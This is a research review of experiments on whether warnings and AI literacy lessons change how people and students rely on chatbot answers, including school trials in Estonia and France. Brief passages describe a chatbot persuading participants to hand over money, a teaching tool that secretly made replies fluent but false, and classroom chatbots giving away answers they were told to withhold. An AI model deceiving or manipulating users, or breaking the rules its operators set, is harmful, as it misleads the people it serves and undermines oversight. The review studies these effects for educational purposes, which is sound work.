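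The contrast between perception and influence is less sharp than the paper's title suggests, because 0.09 is not much smaller than 0.11. The data are compatible with a small effect, up to about 0.2 standard deviations, on people's belief that they were right. There is firmer evidence that the strongest label didn't make people more willing to apologise or make amends. The experiment also can't show whether the labels would have turned people against fair advice, because every participant talked to a flattering chatbot.

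### Experiments in which warnings helped

*Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) provides some of the clearest evidence in favour of general warnings. The researchers showed 419 Americans 18 questions with answers from GPT-3.5. Six answers were genuine, six contained subtle fabrications and six contained obvious ones. In one set, the genuine answer said a colour was white, the subtle fabrication changed it to pale violet, and the obvious one changed it to neon green and claimed that the world's space agencies were keeping it secret. Half of the participants saw a warning with every answer that it might contain inaccurate information. All participants rated each answer's accuracy from 1 to 5.

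| Type of answer | Mean rating without warning | Mean rating with warning |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Subtly false | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Obviously false | 2.56 | 2.30 |

The warning lowered the ratings of false answers but not of genuine ones, so it seems to have helped people tell them apart. With the warning, people rated 57% of obvious fabrications as inaccurate, up from 48%, but still only 32% of subtle ones, up from 25%.

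The participants only had to assess the answers, whereas a student usually has homework to finish. Two-thirds of the answers were false, far more than a student would get from a current assistant. The warning also didn't reduce how often people liked or shared false answers, although it did increase how often they disliked them. Nahar and colleagues suggest that the warning may have worked because their participants, most of whom were educated and comfortable with technology, could recognise falsehoods once they looked for them.

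Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, measured decisions instead of ratings. Participants played clinicians who diagnosed an invented disease from pictures of tissue samples. They had to judge whether a sample contained more dark or light cells, and they practised with feedback until they could do it reliably. An AI system then suggested a diagnosis for each of 60 samples. It was right on 50 and wrong on the other 10, which all had the same mix of colours. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the system.

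The first experiment involved 175 students in three groups. One group read that 20% of the system's recommendations were wrong, another that 80% were correct, and the third read nothing about its accuracy. On samples the AI got wrong, the groups made errors 13%, 20% and 29% of the time, respectively. The difference was statistically clear only between the first and third groups, and only in the second half of the AI-assisted trials. When the AI was right, the first group made at most slightly more errors than the others.

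Knowing how often the system failed wasn't enough for students to resist its mistakes. Those who had received no accuracy information gave the closest estimate of its error rate, 22% compared with an actual rate of about 17%, but they made the most errors.

In a second experiment with 198 adults, a general message that AI systems are fallible and can be biased also reduced errors. On the samples the AI got wrong, people who had read the message made errors about 17% of the time, compared with about 30% for those who hadn't. After the AI was switched off, the error rates on such samples were about 14% and 28%, so the warning also reduced the bias that people carried into their own work.

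People could have achieved these results by ignoring the AI entirely, so the results are not clear evidence of better discrimination. Participants could see which colour was more common and would usually have been right without the AI. In the third experiment, with 243 people, Vicente and Matute found that the warning gave some protection, but participants with AI support still made more errors than those without it. Distrusting everything the AI said would have worked well in this task because it had little to offer, but that approach is much less useful to a student asking about a subject they haven't learned.

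### What may separate the successes from the failures

The experiments suggest that a warning helps most when people can already recognise the error. Vicente and Matute's participants had practised sorting the samples, and many of the falsehoods that Nahar and colleagues used clashed with general knowledge. The LSAT questions were hard, but participants could reread them. The images in Peters and Scharlau's experiments were harder to judge, since people working alone averaged a d′ of only 0.95, or about 68% correct if they favoured neither category. A general warning may therefore work only through knowledge people already have. But the experiments differ in many other ways, and nobody has varied only people's ability to recognise the error.

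If the pattern holds, warnings will help students most in subjects they know. After a warning, a student who has finished a unit on fractions can check a chatbot's explanation for mistakes, but one who has just started the unit can do little except believe the chatbot less.

#### Specificity

A warning about where a system fails could help even a novice by supplying knowledge the novice lacks. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study by Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) in which descriptions of an AI system's failure patterns made people better at detecting errors and relying on the system appropriately. After the 2022 lesson by Chiang and Yin, people likewise relied less on a machine-learning model when its output was uncertain or flawed. A warning can also be specific about the user. In Skitka's flight simulator, warning people about their own mistakes helped, while only ordering them to verify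 made no clear difference.

But more detail isn't always more useful. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 British adults an AI system that assessed skin lesions for signs of melanoma. Four groups first saw either no examples of its output, two confident examples, two unconfident ones, or one of each. A fifth group also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture of a lesion could greatly change the result. Everyone then judged 15 cases.

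The choice of examples made little difference to people's trust. The information about rotation and blurring somewhat affected how they rated individual cases, but the effect depended on the measure and the comparison. It described a specific weakness, but participants couldn't easily use it to tell which of the 15 predictions were wrong. A warning such as "It is often wrong about page numbers" would be more useful to a student, who can see whether an answer contains a page number.

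#### Practice and feedback

People can't learn which advice to doubt if they never find out which advice was wrong. Ventura and colleagues expected participants' trust in the AI to become better calibrated over the 15 cases, but they found no sign that it did. Participants saw the AI's predictions but not the correct diagnoses.

The paper nonetheless describes hands-on experience as the strongest influence. The set of cases a person saw explained about 31% of the variation in how far their case ratings were from the system's actual performance, while the introductory information added only about 3%. Much of that difference probably comes from measuring ratings against the accuracy of the set each person saw. If everyone gives a rating of 70%, people who see a set with 50% accuracy will be 20 points off and people who see a set with 70% accuracy will be exactly right, even if no one has learned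 anything. The set of cases explained only about 6% of the variation in the ratings themselves.

Practice at the task may matter more than practice with the AI. Vicente and Matute's participants received feedback on their own classifications before they saw any advice, which gave them a sound basis for rejecting it. But practice doesn't guarantee success, since Peters and Scharlau's participants, who sorted shapes, also practised with feedback, and the distrust instruction still had opposite effects in the laboratory and online.

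#### Timing and type of system

Peters and Scharlau suggest that a warning may work better if it stays visible. They gave theirs only at the start, whereas an earlier study in which a disclaimer reduced over-reliance showed it throughout. But two other experiments don't fit this pattern. Vicente and Matute also gave their warning only at the start, and it helped. The banners in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues stayed on screen throughout the conversation but hardly changed its influence.

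A warning that helps someone supervise a narrow classifier may be less useful to a student with a chatbot. The AI in the tissue experiment always failed on the same mix of colours, so a careful person could notice the pattern. A chatbot answers questions about many subjects, and its errors don't fall into a single visible category. A person who wants to be right also has a reason to accept a flattering answer, even after a warning.

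### A parallel from news literacy

Researchers have studied the side effects of warnings for longer with false news than with chatbots. In *Echoes of Doubt*, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) tested whether learning about generative AI helps people recognise fabricated news. In November 2023 they randomly assigned 897 Canadian adults to watch one of two videos or none. The first video, two minutes long, showed how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney could produce a fake news story about Vladimir Putin being convicted of war crimes. The second used the same tools to make a poem and a picture about a car made of potatoes.

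Participants then saw eight headlines with pictures, four genuine and four fabricated with AI, and said whether each event had happened. Those who had watched the disinformation video were more likely to call news fake than those who saw no video. Their odds of doing so were 1.16 times as high, which would raise a 50% chance to about 54%. The effect was no stronger for fabricated news than for genuine news. People in both groups could hardly tell the two kinds apart, with an average d′ of 0.14 after the video and 0.12 without one. The art video had no clear effect compared with no video.

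The result looks like a shift in the acceptance threshold, although the evidence for this isn't strong. When the researchers calculated a separate measure of bias for each person, the groups didn't differ reliably. The comments people wrote after the disinformation video do suggest general doubt. Most said it scared them and that they no longer knew what to believe. The video showed that AI could make convincing fakes but gave no advice on recognising them.

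Other research on news has found similar drawbacks. According to Tulin and colleagues, Guess and colleagues (2020) found that media literacy advice made people better at distinguishing genuine from false news, but people also found both kinds less credible, especially false news. Hoes and colleagues (2024) found that common measures against misinformation reduced false beliefs but also increased skepticism towards reliable information.

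A higher threshold for believing headlines can reduce belief in false news more than belief in genuine news, even if people are no better at telling them apart. Suppose people believe 90% of genuine headlines and 60% of false ones, and a lesson changes this to about 70% and 30%. Belief falls by 20 points for genuine headlines and 30 for false ones, so the gap widens from 30 points to 40. Yet d′, which measures discrimination separately from the threshold, is still about 1.03. Reporting only the gap may therefore make a lesson appear to improve judgment when it has only made people more suspicious.

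A meta-analysis by Pfänder and Altay (2025) found that people are better at recognising false news as false than true news as true. Since most news that people see is accurate, extra suspicion could cause more mistakes than it prevents. Some researchers have therefore begun to test ways of raising trust in reliable news.

Warnings may help more with chatbot answers than with headlines, because people tend to believe chatbots but already lean towards disbelieving headlines. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, people recognised 72% of genuine chatbot answers as accurate, but they recognised only 29% of subtle fabrications and 53% of obvious ones as inaccurate. The comparison with headlines is only suggestive, because the studies also differed in their topics, fabrications and rating scales.

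Judging headlines also differs from using an assistant. Asking readers in an experiment whether an event happened prompts them to think about truth. Tulin and colleagues cite research suggesting that people make such judgments unprompted less than 10% of the time in everyday interactions. A student working on an essay may never ask whether an answer is true, and a warning could help just by raising the question.

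Unlike the people in these headline experiments, students can ask the assistant to explain a step, work the problem again or open a textbook, so a doubtful student may end up with a better answer. But doubt can also be a bigger setback for a student than for someone reading the news, because a student who rejects an assistant's explanation still has to solve the problem.

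## What trials of school lessons have found

A lesson can do more than a notice beside a chatbot's answer, such as explain why assistants fail and let students practice dealing with those failures. Few researchers have tested such lessons against a control group in schools. In Estonia, students who read a short text about ChatGPT rejected more of its correct answers. In France, a longer workshop changed how students questioned a chatbot and slightly raised their scores.

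### A four-minute text in Estonia

*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) tested a written lesson with students in their final year of secondary school. The researchers invited 72 schools, ten of which took part, and 42 students completed the online experiment in October 2024. The researchers excluded five students who had spent less than 30 seconds on the lesson and one who had rushed the whole questionnaire. The 30-second rule could remove hasty students only from the group that received the lesson, so the two groups may have differed slightly from the start.

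The final sample had 19 students with the lesson and 17 without it. Both groups read a short introduction to ChatGPT's strengths. The lesson group also read how ChatGPT predicts the next word, how to write a prompt and where it tends to fail. Screenshots showed real mistakes, including an Estonian statesman misidentified as a wrestler. The text advised students to ask a question several times, ask for the reasoning and verify facts elsewhere. The lesson group spent an average of 4.3 minutes reading, compared with 0.9 minutes in the control group.

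Everyone then tried eight puzzles from the Kangaroo mathematics competition, written for pupils about five years younger. Each puzzle came with a screenshot of GPT-4o's solution, and half of these solutions were wrong. Students said whether they would use the solution, and those who said no chose from four other answers.

| | With the lesson | Without it | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
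| Wrong recommendations accepted | 37 of 76 (48.7%) | 38 of 68 (55.9%) | −7 points (−27 to 13) |
| Right recommendations rejected | 28 of 76 (36.8%) | 13 of 68 (19.1%) | +18 points (2 to 33) |

The rise in under-reliance is statistically significant (p = .025), but it is based on only 28 rejections against 13. The fall in over-reliance is not significant. Puppart and Aru give its p-value as .236, which fits a one-sided test (a test only for a reduction). A two-sided test, which they seem to have used for under-reliance, would give about .47. Neither value is significant, and the paper's title is more definite than its data justify. The true effect could be a large reduction in over-reliance or a moderate increase.

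The text warned students that ChatGPT can get even simple mathematical and logical problems wrong, and one of the examples came from the archive of the same competition. The warning was specific to the task, and specific warnings have looked more promising than general ones in research with adults. But all eight puzzles were mathematical or logical, so the warning applied equally to the four right solutions and the four wrong ones.

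#### What counted as rejecting a right answer

Puppart and Aru wanted students to engage with ChatGPT's answer instead of always rejecting it, so they removed that answer from the choices shown to students who said no. A student who rejected a right answer could therefore no longer choose it. In one puzzle, a lion is hidden in one of three rooms. ChatGPT correctly put it in the third room, and students who rejected that answer could not choose the third room afterwards.

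The experiment therefore counts a student as under-reliant even if they wanted to solve the puzzle alone and would have reached the same answer. The lesson ended with a reminder that ChatGPT is a tool, not a replacement for thinking, so some students may have said no out of diligence rather than because they thought ChatGPT was wrong. On real homework, these students would lose time but might still get the right answer.

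However, students who rejected a wrong recommendation did little better than guessing when they worked alone. Across both groups, they found the right answer in 22 of 69 such cases (32%), compared with 25% for guessing among four options. On the two hardest puzzles, about misset clocks and a faulty scale, they succeeded 3 times out of 35. Overall, students got 43% of the puzzles right, while accepting every recommendation would have got them 50%. The missing option accounts for some of that shortfall.

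Students who took longer to decide accepted fewer wrong recommendations (a rank correlation of −0.41). Puppart and Aru see this as a sign that over-reliance comes from fast thinking. But these students also rejected more right recommendations (0.35), so they may have been more suspicious without being better judges. Distrust may also have caused the slower decisions, since a student who has decided not to trust ChatGPT has to spend time on the puzzle.

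Puppart and Aru cite an experiment by Morrill and Noetel (2023) in which a five-minute AI literacy text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance among university students.

### The Estonian results with a better assistant

Judging by the group averages, students who had the lesson were worse at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. Students without the lesson accepted 80.9% of right recommendations and 55.9% of wrong ones, for a d′ of about 0.73. Those with it accepted 63.2% and 48.7%, for a d′ of about 0.37.

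If the lesson had only made students more reluctant to accept recommendations, a fall to 63% acceptance of right ones would have come with a fall to about 35% for wrong ones. Students still accepted 49% of the wrong ones, so at face value they became more suspicious and also worse at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. But the drop in d′, which measures that ability, could easily be chance. Its 95% interval, calculated as if every decision were independent, runs from a fall of about 1 to a gain of about 0.25. The experiment gives no sign that the lesson improved students' judgment, and it is too small to show that the lesson harmed it.

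Puppart and Aru doubt that a general aversion to ChatGPT explains their results, because aversion should also have reduced over-reliance. But their data are consistent with a fall in over-reliance to 35%, so the students could still have simply raised their threshold for trusting ChatGPT.

In the experiment, ChatGPT was wrong half the time by design, which favours students who distrust it. The next table shows what share of students' decisions would be appropriate (accepting a right recommendation or rejecting a wrong one) if ChatGPT were more accurate. This assumes that students would still accept right and wrong recommendations at the rates seen in the experiment.

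| Share of recommendations that are right | With the lesson | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (as in the experiment) | 57.2% | 62.5% |
| 80% | 60.8% | 73.5% |
| 95% | 62.6% | 79.0% |

When the assistant is right 95% of the time, students make about 16 fewer appropriate decisions in every 100 after the lesson. The lesson would leave them better off only if the assistant were right less than about 29% of the time, or if accepting a wrong answer from the 95% assistant did more than about 47 times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

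The assumption is unlikely to hold exactly. Students who met fewer errors would probably become less suspicious, and those who had the lesson might change more because they started out more suspicious. The figures are also uncertain because they come from a sample of 36. But the bottom row is closer to what students now face with this kind of question, since logical deduction is among the strongest skills of the best models of late 2026.

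### A two-hour workshop in France

French researchers first observed students who had received no lesson. In *The Illusion of Understanding*, Abdelghani, Murayama and colleagues (2025) gave 63 students aged 14 and 15 six science problems to solve with ChatGPT, running the older GPT-3.5 model. Each problem came on paper with a suggested prompt, which was either clear and complete or too vague to produce a useful explanation. Students judged the prompt, sent ChatGPT either that prompt or one of their own, rated each reply and explained the science in their own words.

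The students could hardly tell good prompts from bad ones, or good replies from poor ones. Their average d′, a measure of discrimination on which zero is chance, was 0.19 for prompts and 0.07 for replies, neither reliably above zero. They rated 76% of the good replies as useful, but also 71% of the poor ones. They used about three-quarters of the prompts they had judged to be bad. Only 14 of the 63 students ever asked a follow-up question. About half of the final explanations were correct and deep enough to count as a success.

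In this study, a poor reply was one that experts found vague, isolated or circular, so it could still be true. The low d′ therefore shows that students were poor at recognising unhelpful explanations. Recognising false ones is a related skill that may be harder or easier.

In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) then used the same pool of problems to test a two-hour workshop. It began with how language models produce text, why they give incomplete or wrong answers, and why fluent prose is no reason to believe them. The class discussed common faults in chatbot replies. Small groups then practised on tasks unrelated to the later science problems. They received a goal and a prompt, predicted whether the prompt would produce a satisfactory reply, tried it, judged the result, and revised the prompt or continued the conversation if necessary.

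Two days later, these students and a control group without the workshop solved six science problems with a chatbot, usually GPT-4o mini. Three of the suggested prompts were well specified, and three left out information the chatbot needed. The analysis included 116 students aged 13 to 15 from one middle school.

| | Workshop (76 students) | No workshop (40 students) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-specified prompts accepted | 74.4% | 79.2% | .385 |
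| Underspecified prompts accepted | 51.5% | 66.7% | .022 |
| Follow-up questions after accepting an underspecified prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% | < .001 |
| d′ for prompts | 0.53 | 0.28 | .150 |
| Final score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 | .040 |

The workshop seems to have made students warier mainly of bad prompts. They accepted 15 percentage points fewer bad prompts but only 5 points fewer good ones. That pattern would be better than students simply raising their threshold for accepting any prompt, but the evidence for it is weak. Neither the gain in d′ nor the difference between the workshop's effects on bad and good prompts was statistically significant.

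Follow-up questions changed much more. Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop did more to help students act on problems they noticed, which corresponds to the later steps in handling a false answer, than to help them notice problems. Among the trained students who accepted a bad prompt, asking follow-up questions was associated with final answers that scored about 5 points higher out of 20. The control group showed no such benefit, and its follow-up questions may have been less useful.

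The workshop also seems to have reduced the harm from misplaced doubt. Students in the control group scored 4.3 points lower when they replaced a good suggested prompt with their own than when they kept it, while trained students scored 1.6 points higher when they replaced it. A student who can write an equally good prompt loses little by rejecting a good suggestion.

#### Weaknesses of the French trial

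Clerc and colleagues could not randomise individual students. The timetable determined which classes attended the workshop, so those classes may already have been better at science. End-of-year scheduling also caused 27 students who attended the workshop to miss the test, so the analysis excluded them. If these students were weaker or less motivated than their classmates, the trained group's average would have been too high.

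The statistical tests treat students as independent, although whole classes had the same workshop and teachers. This usually makes p-values too small, which matters most for the final scores, where p was already .040. The control group also had no alternative lesson, so some of the effect may come from two extra hours with chatbots and not from what the workshop taught.

To protect privacy, the researchers did not collect the conversations. They report that trained students' judgments of whether a reply was correct depended more on the quality of the prompt behind it (p = .012), which is encouraging. But they had to assume that good prompts had produced good replies and bad prompts poor ones, a pattern they had confirmed in separate tests. They did not record how often students believed a false statement or rejected a true one.

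### Why the two lessons may have had different effects

The Estonian text and the French workshop had much the same factual content but differed in almost everything else. Both explained next-word prediction, warned that fluent answers can be wrong and gave advice on prompts.

| | Puppart and Aru | Clerc and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 36, aged 18 to 19 | 116, aged 13 to 15 |
| Assignment | Random, by student | By class timetable |
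| Length of lesson | About 4 minutes | 2 hours |
| Activity | Reading alone | Discussion and group exercises |
| Practice with a chatbot | None | Predict, try, judge, revise |
| Time until the test | None | 2 days |
| What students accepted or rejected | A finished answer | A suggested question |
| After a rejection | Choose from four other answers | Ask something else |
| Could students question the chatbot further? | No, they saw a screenshot | Yes |
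| Both errors measured? | Yes, for answers | Only for prompts |

Practice is the most obvious explanation for the better result in France. Students who predict how well a prompt will work and then see the reply learn about their own judgment, which they can't learn from a page of examples. A long course alone is unlikely to be enough, since physicians in the Pakistan trial still followed bad advice after 20 hours of AI literacy training.

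The difference in results may be due as much to the tests as to the lessons. Estonian students had just read advice to ask ChatGPT the same question several times and check its facts elsewhere. The test then showed them a screenshot they couldn't question, so they could use little of the advice except to look harder at the reasoning or reject the answer. The French test measured the two skills students had practised, judging prompts and asking follow-up questions. If the tests had been swapped, the French workshop might have looked as ineffective as the Estonian text did, and the text might have produced more follow-up questions.

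A trial that gave both lessons to similar students, with a live chatbot and a known mix of true and false answers, could distinguish between these explanations. It would also show whether students who learn to ask better questions become any better at rejecting falsehoods. Neither experiment tested this, and a chatbot can give a wrong date even when the question is clear and complete.

### What most classroom activities teach

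Few pupils seem to get the kind of practice the French workshop provided. Two 2026 reviews by Krone and Ginster, which Haritz and colleagues cite, give more detail. They cover 126 and 133 machine learning activities.

The smaller review covered 89 activities on supervised learning. In 69 of them, pupils only used a finished model. They designed or substantially changed a model in 17, and acted out the steps of the algorithm in 8. Some activities were counted in more than one category. Open-ended creation appeared only twice in the whole collection.

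The other review looked at the viewpoint from which pupils study an algorithm. Nearly all activities with a technical viewpoint covered how the model works inside, but only about a quarter of those with a societal viewpoint did. A pupil may therefore learn that a hiring program treats women unfairly but not that it copied the pattern from past hiring decisions, and so not know where else to expect the problem.

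Both reviews cover machine learning in general rather than chatbots. Krone and Ginster sorted the activities by the pupil's role and viewpoint, so it is unclear how many activities ask pupils to judge a mix of right and wrong outputs.

Ozturk and colleagues' chatbot-building tool shows how a class could get that practice. Whenever a student's instructions to a chatbot were unclear or contradictory, the tool secretly rewrote the chatbot's reply to be fluent but false. Students could send any reply to another model for a fact-check or put the same question to two models at once. Unlike the garbled map in Charleston, these errors were plausible. But they stopped once the student's instructions were good enough, so a student could conclude that a well-instructed chatbot tells the truth. The researchers studied what students believed and how they designed their chatbots, but not how many planted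 errors the students caught.

### Estonia's national programme

Since Puppart and Aru's experiment, Estonia has started AI Leap, one of the largest school AI programmes in the world. It offers free ChatGPT access to nearly 20,000 students in grades 10 and 11, according to PCWPlus' *Ingyenes ChatGPT hozzáférést biztosít húszezer diáknak Észtország*, a Hungarian news article that cites *The Wall Street Journal*. *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (2026), in the teachers' newspaper Õpetajate Leht, reports that the programme is now expanding to vocational schools.

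The published first-year results cover use and satisfaction. In a survey reported in *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of a report by OpenAI, 794 of 828 teachers said they used AI in their work. Those who estimated how much time it saved them gave an average of 1.8 hours a week. The programme's learning app, ITI, scored 3.07 out of 5 for satisfaction among 182 respondents.

None of these figures shows whether students accept fewer wrong answers or reject more right ones. OpenAI, which supplies the chatbot and benefits from favourable results, concedes that activated accounts, usage and satisfaction are not evidence of learning. It recommends that governments commission independent evaluations that suppliers cannot veto. The University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics has carried out an independent risk analysis, which AI Leap presents on its website. The analysis describes possible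 harms and ways to prevent them, but doesn't measure students' judgment.

An evaluation would have to account for habits students formed before the programme. By early 2024, 90% of Estonian upper-secondary students had used AI for learning, according to Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru ajastul ei tohi ükski õpetaja jääda üksi* (2026). It would also need to allow for large differences between schools. Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru* (2026), written by a participant in AI Leap's student programme, draws on interviews with 22 students and 11 teachers at five schools in the spring of 2026. At some schools, people did not know how to create an account.

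The programme is large enough for a proper trial. Puppart and Aru's whole questionnaire took students about 24 minutes. Researchers would need about 250 students in each group, or 500 of the programme's nearly 20,000, to reliably detect a fall in over-reliance as small as the one Puppart and Aru observed. They would need more students if they assigned whole classes or schools instead of individuals.

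### Why students' ratings of their own AI literacy are a poor measure

A school that relied on students' ratings of how well they understand AI would have been misled about both the Estonian text and the French workshop. Such ratings are much easier to collect than tests of how students use AI.

Right after reading, students who had the full Estonian text felt better informed than the control group about how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely (3.4 versus 2.8 on a four-point scale for wise use). They then rejected nearly twice as large a share of ChatGPT's correct answers as the control group did. In France, students' behaviour changed but their self-ratings hardly did. Clerc and colleagues gave the trained students a questionnaire on their attitudes, trust and familiarity with AI before and after the workshop, and no single part of it changed reliably. A school relying on the questionnaires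 alone would therefore have chosen the Estonian text over the French workshop.

Self-ratings also did not predict which students did well. Across all 116 French students, the final score had a correlation of 0.01 with the AI questionnaire and 0.04 with a questionnaire on how well students monitor their own thinking. Likewise, in the American programming experiment, self-rated AI literacy was unrelated to either kind of mistake.

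The result also weakens an argument for teaching distrust. In the earlier French study, Abdelghani and colleagues found that students with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at telling good prompts from bad (r = −0.49), and that those more critical of its fairness asked more follow-up questions. They concluded that "healthy skepticism" protects students. Clerc and colleagues gave nearly the same questionnaire to almost twice as many students and found no reliable link between any of the questionnaire's scores and students' behaviour. So half an hour of reading that makes students more critical of AI may not make them better at using it.

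One reason self-ratings fail is that students seldom find out about their mistakes. A student who copies a false date and isn't corrected has no reason to lower their opinion of their own judgment. In the earlier study, students who were more confident that they already knew the topic were, if anything, worse at recognising a poor reply.

The questions are another problem. *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 152 students in Shanghai with a common AI literacy questionnaire, which asks how far they agree, for example, that AI is closely related to their daily life or that they can master the relevant skills. An enthusiastic student can agree with both statements and still believe a reference that a chatbot made up. Self-rated literacy was only weakly related to trust in chatbots (r = 0.10, which could be due to chance), and the researchers concluded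 from interviews that teenagers tend to overestimate their literacy.

One of the teenagers said that if they were unsure of a multiple-choice question and chose B, but the chatbot answered D, they would definitely believe the chatbot. This is a sensible policy if the student is guessing and the chatbot is usually right about such questions, but a questionnaire on trust can't distinguish it from over-reliance.

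Knowledge tests are more objective than self-ratings, but a student who correctly defines "hallucination" in an exam may still accept one from a chatbot. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior*, object to both measures in courses for teachers. They cite research in which people's ratings of their own AI competence correlated only weakly with the competence they could demonstrate.

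### What teachers did after a course

Xiao and colleagues examined what teachers did rather than asking them what they had learned. They followed 87 higher-education teachers who took an online course on AI's capabilities and limits, prompt writing, and evaluating output. As an assignment, the teachers built 214 chatbots for their own work. Between February 2025 and July 2026, students, colleagues and other users held 902 conversations with 36 of these chatbots.

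The teachers had learned about AI's limits, but the instructions they wrote for their chatbots covered those limits unevenly. Of the 187 sets of instructions they had edited, all described what the chatbot should do, 71% addressed at least one limitation, and only 10% addressed the risk of invented information.

Most teachers tried out their chatbots, but mainly in the ways they expected people to use them. Their tests covered 91% of the kinds of ordinary use that later occurred. They covered only 6 of the 23 cases in which users of a particular chatbot tried to misuse it, for example by getting it to give them answers or write their essays. In 92% of the cases where a chatbot gave away answers it should have withheld, the teacher had already instructed it not to but hadn't tried to get it to break that rule.

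Chatbots whose makers had held more test conversations failed just as often in use, although a sample of 36 chatbots is too small to rule out a moderate benefit. Xiao and colleagues recommend collecting the failures that occur in real use and teaching the next group of teachers to test for them. The same method could work for students' checks. A student who tries an assistant only on questions it can answer correctly will learn to trust it, however diligently they check, so a teacher could supply the kinds of question on which it has recently failed.

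The course had no test at the start and no comparison group, so the record shows how trained teachers behave but not what the training changed. It also provides little evidence about over-reliance and under-reliance, because the researchers compared the chatbots' replies with their instructions and did not record whether users believed the replies.

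## Whether distrust makes students stop using assistants, and what that costs

A lesson in distrust could do the most damage by making students stop using assistants. This would happen only if learning about an assistant's flaws lowers students' trust in it, lower trust makes them use it less, and using it less leaves them worse off. Researchers have studied each step, but mostly with different people and methods. No study appears to have followed students from a skeptical curriculum to their use of assistants months later. Clerc and colleagues tested students only two days after their workshop in France.

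### From knowledge of AI to lower trust

The best-known evidence is *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025), which found that people who know less about AI are more willing to use it. In an online sample of 301 people, 64% predicted the opposite.

One of their seven studies involved 234 undergraduates, who answered 25 multiple-choice questions about AI and then read a sample of ChatGPT's writing. They rated how much they would use such a tool for four writing assignments, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (handing in its text unchanged). Each extra correct answer was associated with a rating 0.05 points lower, or half a point for ten more correct answers. This is only a correlation, because the researchers didn't teach students about AI to see whether their ratings would fall. Students who do well on such a test may also write better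 and need less help.

People can be less willing to use AI without distrusting it. In another of the studies, with 1,000 adults, people who knew more about AI rated it as more capable and feared it less, but were less interested in using it. Tully and colleagues think this is because AI seems more magical to people who don't know how it works. When a task didn't seem to need distinctly human qualities, people who knew more were instead more willing to give it to AI. A lesson on next-word prediction might therefore make ChatGPT less exciting without making students doubt its answers.

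The link between knowing more about AI and using it less may also be weaker for chatbots than for other AI products. Inouzhe Valdes (2026), in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, reanalysed a study in which Tully and colleagues asked 401 adults how often they had used five kinds of AI tool. People who knew more about AI were clearly less likely to have tried image generators, health apps and other tools that don't mainly produce text. For writing assistants such as ChatGPT, the link was significant with the controls that Tully and colleagues had used (p = .010) but not after adjusting for age, income and some other traits (p = .387), so the evidence for chatbots is inconclusive.

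Surveys that ask people to rate their own AI literacy find the opposite. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) found that, among 934 people in China, those who rated their literacy higher trusted generative AI much more (standardised coefficient 0.69). But self-ratings may partly reflect enthusiasm for AI, which would explain why they give a different result from a knowledge test.

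Knowing more about AI may also encourage both cautious and thoughtless reliance on it. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Dual Pathways from AI Literacy to AI Reliance*, surveyed 508 people who used chatbots for health information. More literate users tended to rely on the chatbots more cautiously. But they also saw the chatbots as more transparent and trusted them more, and that trust went with more thoughtless reliance. The study surveyed people only once, so the order of these steps is an assumption.

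*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that teaching can lower trust. The researchers assigned 274 American adults to either watch an 11-minute video on the history of AI or take an interactive tutorial in which they played a language model in training. On a seven-point scale, average trust in AI fell from 5.13 to 4.70 after the tutorial and from 4.91 to 4.54 after the video. The researchers suggest that trust fell in both groups because both lessons discussed AI's limits. But the study had no comparison group without a lesson, so some of the fall could come from answering the same question twice.

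A chatbot then tried to persuade each participant to give to charity, hand over money for no stated cause, or choose a particular hotel. Its odds of success were 42% lower in the tutorial group, although trust had fallen by about the same amount in both groups. The tutorial therefore changed people's behavior in ways that the trust question did not capture. It also made people somewhat less likely to agree to the honest charity appeal, which looks more like general resistance than better judgment. Fan and colleagues did not measure whether anyone used AI less afterwards.

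### From lower trust to less use

Many people use assistants they don't trust. BusinessGhana's *As more Americans adopt AI tools fewer say they can trust* reports that 76% of the nearly 1,400 Americans in a Quinnipiac University poll said they trusted AI only sometimes or rarely. Yet the share who had never used it had fallen from 33% in April 2025 to 27%. Gallup (2026) found a similar pattern among 1,572 Americans aged 14 to 29. K-12 Dive (2026) reports that the share who felt excited about AI fell from 36% to 22% in a year and the share who felt angry rose from 22% to 31%. Weekly use still rose by four percentage points, to 51%.

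These polls describe whole populations, so some people who lost trust may have cut back while others started using AI. Use might also have grown faster if people had trusted AI more.

Among individuals, the link between trust and use seems modest. In the Chinese survey, people whose trust was one standard deviation higher used AI about 0.31 standard deviations more often. Even if trust caused all of this difference, a lesson that lowered trust by a third of a standard deviation would reduce use by only about a tenth of a standard deviation. The true effect could be smaller, because using AI often may lead people to trust it.

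Trust may affect whether students use an assistant mainly by making it seem more useful. *What Drives Students' Use of AI Chatbots?* (2026) found no significant direct link between students' trust in chatbots and their intention to use them. Students who trusted chatbots more found them more useful and easier to use, and trust was indirectly linked to intention through these beliefs. On this account, a student who doubts an assistant but finds that it saves an hour on homework will probably keep using it.

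Convenience can also outweigh trust. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), eight students compared explanations from people and from AI. They trusted human experts more but relied more on AI, partly because they could ask it questions without fear of being judged. The study shows that this happens, but its sample is too small to estimate how often.

#### After people meet a false answer

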